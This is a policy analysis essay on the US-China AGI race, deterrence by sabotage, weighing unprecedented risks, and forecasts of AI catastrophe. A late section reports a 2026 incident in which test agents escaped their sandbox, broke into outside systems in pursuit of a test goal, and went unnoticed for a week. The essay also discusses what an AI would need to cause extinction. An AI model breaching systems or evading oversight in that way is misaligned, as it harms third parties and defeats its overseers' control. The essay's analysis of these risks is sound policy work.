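Belief in a winner-takes-all race was part of the reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions this belief and says it also drives hundreds of billions of dollars in corporate investment. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* compares the idea to the Assyrians' use of iron to expand their power, and describes the fear that the first country to make a decisive breakthrough would reach "civilizational escape velocity".

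The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, a Washington think tank, makes the more ordinary economic case that the United States must lead in AGI as it led in electrification and digital technology. Horowitz and Kahn's point that no single country captured the market for electricity is a good reply.

A country with AGI could gain an advantage through hacking, weapons research or economic output. Hacking would probably work fastest, but rivals could repair the flaws being exploited once they had similar tools, which is why Danzig calls such an advantage perishable. Weapons research would take longer to produce an advantage because factories would have to build whatever automated scientists designed.

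An economic lead might last the longest. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, models when an early lead in AGI reinforces itself and when it fades. As an invented example, suppose two blocs have equal incomes, and one reaches AGI two years before the other. For those two years its economy grows by 10 percent a year and its rival's by 3 percent, which puts it 14 percent ahead. If the rival then gets AGI and also grows by 10 percent a year, the leader stays 14 percent ahead, a useful but hardly decisive lead. If the rival manages only 6 percent because the leader has already bought up the best chips and hired the best engineers, the leader will be more than twice as rich as its rival 20 years after it reached AGI.

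Sytsma's model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* covers income but not military power, alliances or third countries. It is still useful because it suggests that rivals' incomes might not converge even without an intelligence explosion. So skeptics who have ruled out runaway AI research haven't ruled out a lasting lead, though rivals would have 20 years to respond to a lead that took 20 years to build.

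A lead could also hurt the country that holds it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI might reduce Washington's or Beijing's influence as well as increase it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes one way this could happen. As the United States tries harder to protect its lead, a cornered China could look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait, while middle powers and technology companies try to build AI outside either superpower's control.

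### Copying and stealing

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with similar scores on many tests. The Cipher Brief more recently estimated China's lag at two to three months. Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European, but these counts reflect the size of each industry more than how far behind anyone is. In May 2026, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* still put the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing. It credited China with low-cost models, abundant energy, many AI engineers and control over critical parts of the hardware supply chain.

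China's lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times China's AI cluster capacity in May 2025. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a developer with a fifth of the chips would need about a year and a half to match a rival's model. National totals are a rough guide to how much computing power one company can devote to one model. But a lag of a few months suggests that Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, whether through published research, distillation or theft.

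Theft helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. Brundage thinks the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers, so he expects other countries to stay close behind the United States. Stokes considers whether the United States might reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China built it first. He thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify this "legally and normatively", but notes that the US government isn't organised for that kind of espionage.

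A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With a fifth of America's computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies of a stolen automated researcher. This is a good reason to doubt that theft would cancel a lead completely, and Brundage also expects computing power to be the main limit on countries that come second.

Automated research could make a short lead matter more. If a laboratory six months ahead doubles its pace, it makes progress that would once have taken a year before its rival reaches the same point and speeds up too. The lead is still six months, but the gap between their models is twice as wide. At ten times the old pace, the gap would be five years' worth of progress. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive is therefore much more plausible with a tenfold speed-up than with the roughly twofold one that METR measured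 at Anthropic.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Washington had few bombs and was reluctant to use them. A government might use a cyberweapon more readily, but the episode shows that having a powerful weapon first doesn't guarantee control over a rival.

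Fearon argues that AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so it no longer needs a large economy or army to survive. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A much richer country can lose a nuclear crisis if it cares less about what is at stake.

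To undermine nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike, so it would have little reason to trust the 99 percent figure. The defender could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If missile defences improved greatly, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country beforehand.

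A concerned analyst can reply that the chances may not be independent, because a cyberattack on the command network might disable every launcher at once. Fearon expects such an effect to be temporary, and thinks states could isolate their nuclear networks more thoroughly and protect their signals with printed random codes. He admits he isn't sure what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he thinks no one can discuss policy usefully if AGI can do anything that physics allows.

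Fearon gives a good reason to expect nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. But some of his countermeasures, such as smuggled warheads and missiles that nobody can contact after launch, would preserve deterrence while making an accident or a misunderstanding much more dangerous.

Fearon's argument also allows for serious losses short of conquest. AGI could help a country defeat a non-nuclear opponent, or seize territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Fearon points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects better targeting to favour defenders in general, since attackers have to cross open ground, but he also thinks it could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An American planner could therefore accept his argument about nuclear weapons and still worry about China getting AGI first.

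### Whether the race itself is the danger

Like Mitre, Mueller worries that beliefs about AGI could cause a war even if arriving first would bring no lasting advantage. He examines the danger of preventive attack, in which a state tries to wreck a rival's AI programme before the rival becomes too strong.

RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of arriving first and the perceived risks. A simpler version shows how much that decision depends on the size of the prize. In this version, each country that speeds up lowers both countries' payoffs by 3, because hurried work makes accidents and misuse more likely. If only one speeds up, it wins the prize and the other loses the same amount.

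| Choice | Payoffs if the prize is 10 | Payoffs if the prize is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one speeds up | 7 for that country, −13 for the other | −1 for that country, −5 for the other |
| Both speed up | −6 each | −6 each |

With a prize of 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had raced. With a prize of 2, each does better by holding back. Two governments that expect AGI to bring decisive advantage may therefore race even if they fully understand the dangers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a similar analysis to cumulative risks such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the table, such risks would have to raise the cost until it exceeds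 the prize.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are. She notes that similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She would rather move quickly, provided governments can follow one another's progress through test results, computing use and other signs. Once AGI arrived, it could simulate how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

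Brundage thinks speed makes the risks worse. Companies that once held models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and the three leading companies have said in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He also fears a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

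Two other papers in the collection cast doubt on Kreps's hopes for simulation. Fearon argues that AGI won't be able to predict whether a particular war will happen, because the outcome depends on too many invisible interactions. Mueller expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to forecast, because there is so little history to learn from. Mueller also finds strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, which counts against Brundage's flash war scenario. But past wars didn't involve software that could escalate faster than people could follow, so this evidence may not apply to future wars.

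Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments could verify a treaty limiting AI, because civilian and military systems look alike and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or special chips. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s both countries had put their missiles in underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground.

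Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join an agreement because they would lose business if excluded. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could otherwise have lost $600 million a year. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that if arriving first gave one state a massive advantage, the temptation to cheat would be too strong for any agreement. An agreement could therefore work only if those racing to build AGI are wrong to expect such an advantage.

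### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that arriving first could bring an enormous advantage, and their argument relies on rivals' fear of it. They consider it relatively easy to sabotage a rival's project, and say the threat of sabotage already deters the AI superpowers, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They would combine this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces.

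Mueller treats the threat of attacks on AI projects as something to prevent. He describes three ways to discourage them: protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals that they have little to fear. These can conflict. If a country hardens its data centres, its rivals can no longer count on being able to stop it, which weakens Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Leaving the data centres exposed to reassure those rivals also makes them vulnerable to other attackers.

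Mueller also doubts that sabotage would be easy. America's AI industry is large and spread out, so crippling it with physical strikes would take an attack too large to launch anonymously. An attack small enough to hide would probably do limited damage. The arms analyst William Hartung has warned that American strikes on Chinese data centres would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". Threats of the most effective sabotage are therefore the least credible, because a government might rather fall behind than start such a war.

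A government would also have to know when to act. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less access. A company racing to improve its products also looks much like a state-backed bid for dominance. The government could therefore start a war over an ordinary product if it acted on suspicion, or act too late if it waited for proof.

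Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. Even a modest chance of losing a project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might discourage investors, and Cold War leaders often left it unclear what would provoke them. Ambiguity is more dangerous with AI, though, because a company could cross a rival's red line without its own government knowing the line existed.

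Brundage wants to reduce the ambiguity by having countries agree on safety and security standards, check compliance partly by tracking AI chips, and respond to violations with graduated penalties. These could begin with cutting off chip supplies and reach military action by a coalition only in extreme cases. A strike would then respond to a known violation rather than a guess about a rival's intentions. The hard part is getting the United States and China to agree on the standards.

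If Fearon is right, MAIM is also less necessary, because a nuclear state that could survive a rival's AGI has much less reason to risk war to stop it. But this helps only if that state's leaders believe they could survive. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, which is difficult when AI companies attract investment by exaggerating it.

### What China is trying to do

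Racing to build AGI makes most sense if a rival is racing too. Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China aren't converging on the same path. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and that its leaders haven't made it a national priority. They want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much as Ding argues.

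The evidence suggests that Beijing isn't running a national project to reach AGI first, though it is helping to build much of what such a project would need. But Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government could adopt their goal later, and outsiders might be slow to notice, since spreading AI through an economy and racing to build the most advanced models both take a lot of chips and electricity.

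Anthropic argues that it matters who leads in AI even if there is no race and no decisive military advantage to be won. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that limit. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from policies that hold them back, but its argument is serious because police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

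### Findings that should change the advice

China's lag is the easiest of these disputed points to measure. If Chinese models fell two years behind as American laboratories automated more of their research, skeptics such as Horowitz and Kahn would have to give more weight to leading at the frontier. If a Chinese laboratory matched, within four months, an American model that had done much of the research behind its own development, advocates of racing should stop promising a lasting lead and put more money into defences and adoption. Governments could also hire expert hackers to test the laboratories' security. As long as the testers could steal a finished model, a faster American programme would speed up China's too, and securing the laboratories should come first, as Aschenbrenner himself argues.

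Fearon's position would be much weaker if navies could track every missile submarine continuously in exercises, or if an AI system broke into a properly isolated nuclear command network in a test. Governments would keep such results secret, but other countries' behaviour might reveal them. If several nuclear powers suddenly moved their submarines, built many more warheads or kept bombers in the air, it would probably be because they had lost some confidence in their ability to retaliate.

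If China set an official target date for AGI or ordered companies to pool their chips in one programme, the case for American mobilisation would be stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about sabotage would also be more urgent, because each government would have a specific project to fear. Frelinger and Mueller would need to change their advice least, since they want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes.

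## How much weight unprecedented risks deserve

A government that wants to concentrate on avoiding disaster, as Frelinger and Mueller advise, must decide which possible disasters to take seriously. No AI system has killed millions of people or permanently escaped human control, so analysts cannot estimate the odds from past cases. AGI-concerned analysts tend to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so even a small chance of catastrophe can determine policy. AGI-skeptical analysts more often want a precedent, or at least a well-understood mechanism, before they let a threat influence policy.

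### Multiplying, or asking for a mechanism

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a flu pandemic will kill 20 million people in the next decade, and a 1 percent chance that AI will kill a billion. The expected deaths are 2 million from flu and 10 million from AI, so an official who goes by expected deaths should worry five times as much about AI, even though the AI catastrophe is ten times less likely. An official who wants a precedent would instead plan for flu and set AI aside, because the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people and scientists know how flu spreads.

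Multiplying a threat's probability by its harm lets whoever describes the threat choose how large the harm is. If the harm has no upper limit, any probability above zero is enough, and someone could demand billions of dollars to guard against a danger they made up. Invented threats can also call for opposite policies. One person may fear that AGI will kill everyone, and another that without AGI humanity will have no cure for some future plague. If nobody has evidence about either probability, a government can't use multiplication to decide which of them to believe.

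This objection has less force in security policy than in philosophy, because planners mostly count people who are alive today. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. The figure becomes much larger only if the planner also counts possible future people. With 100 trillion of them, the same chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. An analyst who counts only the living can multiply probabilities by deaths without having to take every invented threat seriously, but still needs some reason to think the chance of extinction is nearer one in a hundred than one in a billion.

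Requiring a precedent has the opposite weakness, because it gives no warning of the first case. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, quotes the warning in Kissinger's last book against trial and error "when there is but a single trial". If people lost control of a superintelligence for good, the precedent would come too late to use. But there may be more than one trial. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, people will have a chance to learn.

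Scientists can sometimes assess an unprecedented risk by studying its mechanism, rather than multiplying a guessed probability by the number of people who could die. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out. Nobody has a theory of trained AI models that would allow a similar calculation, which is a large part of why this dispute has lasted.

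### Nuclear war and the one percent doctrine

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, but governments have planned against one since the 1940s, having seen at Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do. Goldstein points out that the United States and the Soviet Union contained the danger while competing fiercely, because neither wanted a disaster, and he hopes the United States and China could do the same with AI.

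The American atomic bomb programme began before anyone had shown that a bomb would work. The government's first grant for uranium research, in 1939, was $6,000. Physicists didn't achieve a chain reaction until December 1942, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion. Officials spent most of that money after the evidence had improved.

Skeptics can cite the same decades. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and within a year or so satellite photographs showed that the gap favoured the United States. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the computers of the American warning system and briefly looked like a Soviet attack. Preparing for a catastrophe can therefore create its own dangers. Because the war never came, nobody can say how much of the planning was necessary.

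The skeptics' favourite cautionary example dates from the months after September 11, 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney learned that a Pakistani nuclear scientist had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book, Cheney said that even a 1 percent chance of such scientists giving al-Qaeda the bomb had to count "as a certainty in terms of our response". The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* says this separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard for acting.

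Cheney's rule treats a 1 percent chance of an attack as a certainty, instead of multiplying the attack's cost by its probability. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening, multiplying justifies spending up to $10 billion to prevent it, while Cheney's rule would justify up to $1 trillion. Concerned analysts can therefore reject his doctrine and still act on small probabilities. ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* makes a similar point, that a chance below 1 percent sometimes justifies some kind of action.

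The doctrine also leaves out the harm that the response may do, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "substitute risks". The philosopher Jeremy Waldron applied the idea to Iraq in his 2008 review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books. The United States invaded in 2003 partly to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. He turned out to have none, and the war led to the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

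The Iraq war supports the skeptics less clearly than they suggest, though. Waldron notes that very few of those who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1 percent. Some might have said one in three or one in five, and at those odds multiplying probability by harm would also have favoured strong action unless officials counted the harm the war would do. Asking for a precedent wouldn't have ruled out the threat either, since Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. Officials who had looked hard at the evidence of current weapons and at the harm an invasion would do would have had good reasons to hesitate under either rule.

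Probability may not have been the main consideration anyway. According to Commonweal, Suskind argued that the administration invaded to show that it would enforce its new rules on hostile states. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the administration didn't treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty, and concludes that the doctrine was a way to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis. This part of the episode matters most for AGI, because almost anything has a 1 percent chance, so officials who are allowed to treat small chances as certainties can choose which ones. Incentives make this worse, since analysts and policymakers too often gain from being alarmist and wrong, according to The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination*.

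Cass-Beggs and da Mota use their 5 percent threshold, which may look like Cheney's, to argue that governments should have plans. Planning requires much less evidence than an invasion does. Congress took a similar approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which led to an assessment of six threats, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI. RAND (2024) estimated their likelihood "where feasible" and found that the overall risk had been rising. The assessors had much less evidence for AI than for asteroids, where astronomers can count craters and track objects.

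### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined how AI could cause human extinction instead of estimating the probability. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his colleagues doubted such numbers were much use to policymakers. They started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered whether AI could kill everyone and ignored whether it would want to.

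The nuclear war scenario didn't refute the team's hypothesis. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team couldn't determine whether engineered pandemics were a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule them out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The main obstacle to extinction is that isolated communities would survive unless something hunted them down. The third scenario was deliberately heating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. The team judged this a true extinction threat that could refute its hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

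Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways: extinction as an objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. The team thought someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident, but that extinction itself wouldn't happen by accident.

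The study gives both sides something specific to argue about, which a probability of 5 percent does not. But its standard is so strict that the result has little bearing on the dangers that worry most security planners. By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would not count as extinction, because more than 800,000 people would survive.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI that gained control over people this way could decide their fate later. The example leaves out the German army that was already in the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equally frightening means of enforcing its demands. Even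 so, the objection reveals a gap in RAND's list, because an AI that ruled living people could order them to maintain it and wouldn't need to survive without them.

The group also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that RAND's staff could think of. This objection is weaker, for the reason Fearon gave about nuclear deterrence. If the machine can do anything, no one can say anything useful about policy. RAND's experts also disagree with each other. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two say that AI isn't currently an irreversible threat, since humanity has a long record of recovering from disasters, while two others say that it does threaten humanity's future.

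### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks people for numerical estimates. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, before the summer's incidents, it surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

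| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

A tenth of humanity is a little over 800 million people. Multiplying that by the experts' probabilities gives at least 650,000 expected deaths by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 8 million if it is rapid. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. An official who accepted the experts' figures would therefore find AI catastrophe a smaller problem than malaria over the next few years if progress is slow and a larger one if it is rapid, even without counting people not yet born. So the dispute over trends directly affects the dispute over how much weight unprecedented risks deserve.

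A median forecast can mislead analysts who use it to calculate expected deaths. If nine forecasters put a risk at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 20 percent, the median is 0.1 percent but the average is about 2 percent. Using the average makes expected deaths about 20 times higher, almost entirely because of one person's answer. A skeptic can fairly ask why that person should decide policy, though the most worried forecaster may know something the others don't.

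Experts and superforecasters agree fairly closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. The threshold for such an event is low. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, and people don't treat those crashes as a sign that humans are losing control of aircraft. A forecaster who regards AI as a normal technology could easily answer 70 percent.

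The groups have differed much more about the worst outcomes. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1 percent. For extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The tournament gives little reason to trust either group's forecasts of an event that has never happened.

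For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together to see what divided them. Neither side moved much. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and resolving one of the best short-term cruxes they found was expected to close the gap by about one point. Their forecasts of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30 percent among skeptics and 40 percent among the concerned. The skeptics evidently find the danger plausible, but many seem to expect it later or expect people to have time to respond.

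Some expert survey estimates are hard to take at face value. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carried at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. Either the risks overlap heavily or "catastrophic" means something much milder than 800 million deaths. Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who has given his own estimate, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

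### AI agents in real systems

Analysts have had real incidents to argue about since July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to test how well they could hack, and they broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that the agents were looking for information that would help them in the test, and that Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own testing and found breaches they hadn't known about. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging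 Face.

Concerned analysts see this as an observed case of the behaviour that theorists of loss of control have long predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it because it helped with a goal they had been given. According to CNAS (2026), OpenAI apparently didn't know that its models had got out until Hugging Face announced the break-in about a week later. CNAS warns that companies may be missing other incidents. Amodei argued in September that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

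Skeptics blame the people who ran the test. Leah Siskind, a former Department of Homeland Security official, points out in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026) that people turned down the safety limits, designed the sealed environment, and gave the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. She thinks these decisions were all avoidable, and notes that the break-in didn't hurt ordinary people. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and criticizes inflated claims. Other skeptics suspect that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous.

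Siskind's facts are hard to dispute, but they don't count much against the concerned reading. The 1979 false alarm was also a human mistake involving a test, and it made people more worried about nuclear weapons. If ordinary carelessness can let hundreds of agents out, planners should ask how often companies are careless. The reduced safeguards are a better reason for doubt, because they make the incident weak evidence about the models most people use. They matter less to analysts worried about theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards too.

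Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, accepts parts of both readings. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done it for years. But he thinks the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems, and he expects people to look back on the incident as an inflection point.

RAND's four requirements offer one way to see how far the incidents went.

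| What AI would need to cause extinction | What the incidents showed |
|---|---|
| Extinction as an objective | Nothing; the agents wanted to do well in a test |
| Control of key physical systems | Nothing; the agents entered computer systems |
| Persuading people and hiding its actions | Something; OpenAI apparently missed the break-in for about a week |
| Running without human maintainers | Nothing |

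Loss of control is a lower bar than extinction, but the July incident only partly met it. The agents clearly acted outside human direction, but OpenAI contained them once it found out. It is still uncomfortable that they went undetected for a week, because OpenAI could not try to regain control until it knew it had lost it.

### What would make loss of control an ordinary threat

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published before the July incidents, judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The incidents are evidence about some of these abilities, and more evidence could come without a catastrophe. The most telling would be if a company noticed that its agents were misbehaving,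 tried to stop them and failed for several days. Skeptics would also find it harder to blame the set-up if agents broke into outside systems during ordinary work, with all their safeguards on.

Security agencies treat a threat as ordinary when they can count it. Nuclear regulators grade accidents on an international scale from 0 to 7, so a small leak and Chernobyl appear in the same records, and the small events help show where a large one might come from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) proposes a similar scale for loss of control of AI. It puts three recent incidents at Level 2, including one that involved a Claude agent in a British government-permitted test. Such a scale is useful only if companies report every incident. Analysts also need to know how many agents were running, because ten escapes among a thousand agents would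 mean something very different from ten among a billion.

With such records, an analyst could check whether incidents become more frequent or more serious as models improve. If they did while the safeguards and the kind of work stayed the same, the concerned side could extrapolate from a trend instead of relying on a scenario. If far more capable agents ran for years with fewer incidents, skeptics could reasonably treat what happened in July as a temporary early problem.

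Amodei, on the concerned side, said in September that a swarm could potentially take over the entire internet within six to 12 months if capabilities kept accelerating without sufficient guardrails. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, that wouldn't prove him wrong, since he could credit the guardrails, just as nobody can tell how much nuclear planning prevented a war. Comparing developers would be more informative. If those with weak safeguards had no more trouble than those with strong ones, despite using equally capable models, guardrails couldn't explain why there was no takeover.

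## Whether preparing is a cheap hedge or a costly distortion

"Preparing for AGI" can mean a few analysts reading technical papers or a national project costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and a single proposal can include both. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered to the next defence authorisation bill, the North Carolina congressman Harrigan (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon. It would watch China's progress, rehearse crises, plan how to protect model weights and advise on export controls. Harrigan also asked the department to assess whether it should run a "centralized, highly secure" AGI project of its own, which an official could oppose while supporting the rehearsals.

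The table compares seven measures. The costs are rough rankings, not budget estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Value if AGI is near | Value if it isn't | Who supports or opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring office | Very low | Earlier warning that a company or rival is speeding up | Better knowledge of ordinary AI | Mitre and Harrigan support it; hardly anyone opposes it |
| Crisis exercises | Very low | Officials know whom to call and what to shut down | Practice for any large cyberattack | RAND runs them; hardly anyone opposes them |
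| Government testing of models | Low to moderate | Finds dangerous abilities before wide use | Finds ordinary faults and builds trust | Brundage supports common standards; officials in a hurry resist delay |
| Security for model weights | Moderate to high | Makes it harder for a rival to steal a finished system | Protects trade secrets | Aschenbrenner considers it urgent; companies would bear much of the cost |
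| Export controls | High | Leaves rivals fewer chips for automated research | Slows rivals' use of ordinary AI, but encourages them to make their own chips | Sullivan supports them; Nvidia's Huang opposes them |
| State-led AGI programme | Very high | Might secure a lead, or provoke an attack | Some useful power stations and chip factories | The USCC supports it; Horowitz and Kahn oppose a crash programme |
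| Limits on development | Low to very high, depending on where the limit lies | Might prevent loss of control | Delays useful products if the limit is too strict | Cass-Beggs and da Mota support them; President Trump opposes a slowdown |

### When a hedge pays

A hedge is a measure taken now, at some cost, to limit the damage if an uncertain event happens. It is worth taking when the chance of the event is greater than the cost of the hedge divided by the harm it would avoid. As an invented example, suppose a monitoring office costs 1 unit and would avoid 50 units of harm if AGI arrived, while a national programme costs 100 and would avoid 200. The office is worth having if the chance of AGI arriving is above 2 percent, and the programme only if it is above 50 percent. On these numbers, anyone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance should support the office and reject the programme.

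A preparedness measure usually prevents only a small fraction of the harm an event would cause. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a $20 million office would reduce the damage by a tenth of one percent, the office would prevent $1 billion of harm. It would therefore break even if the disaster had a 2 percent chance of happening. An analyst who divides $20 million by the full $1 trillion gets a threshold of 0.002 percent, which makes almost any office seem worth opening.

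The cost and the chance also have to cover the same period. If the office costs $20 million a year, it costs $100 million over five years, and the break-even chance over those years is 10 percent. With Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 5 percent chance within five years, the office would have to reduce the damage by at least 0.2 percent to justify its cost. That is a small reduction for an office that might give a few weeks' warning, but somebody should have to explain how the office would achieve it.

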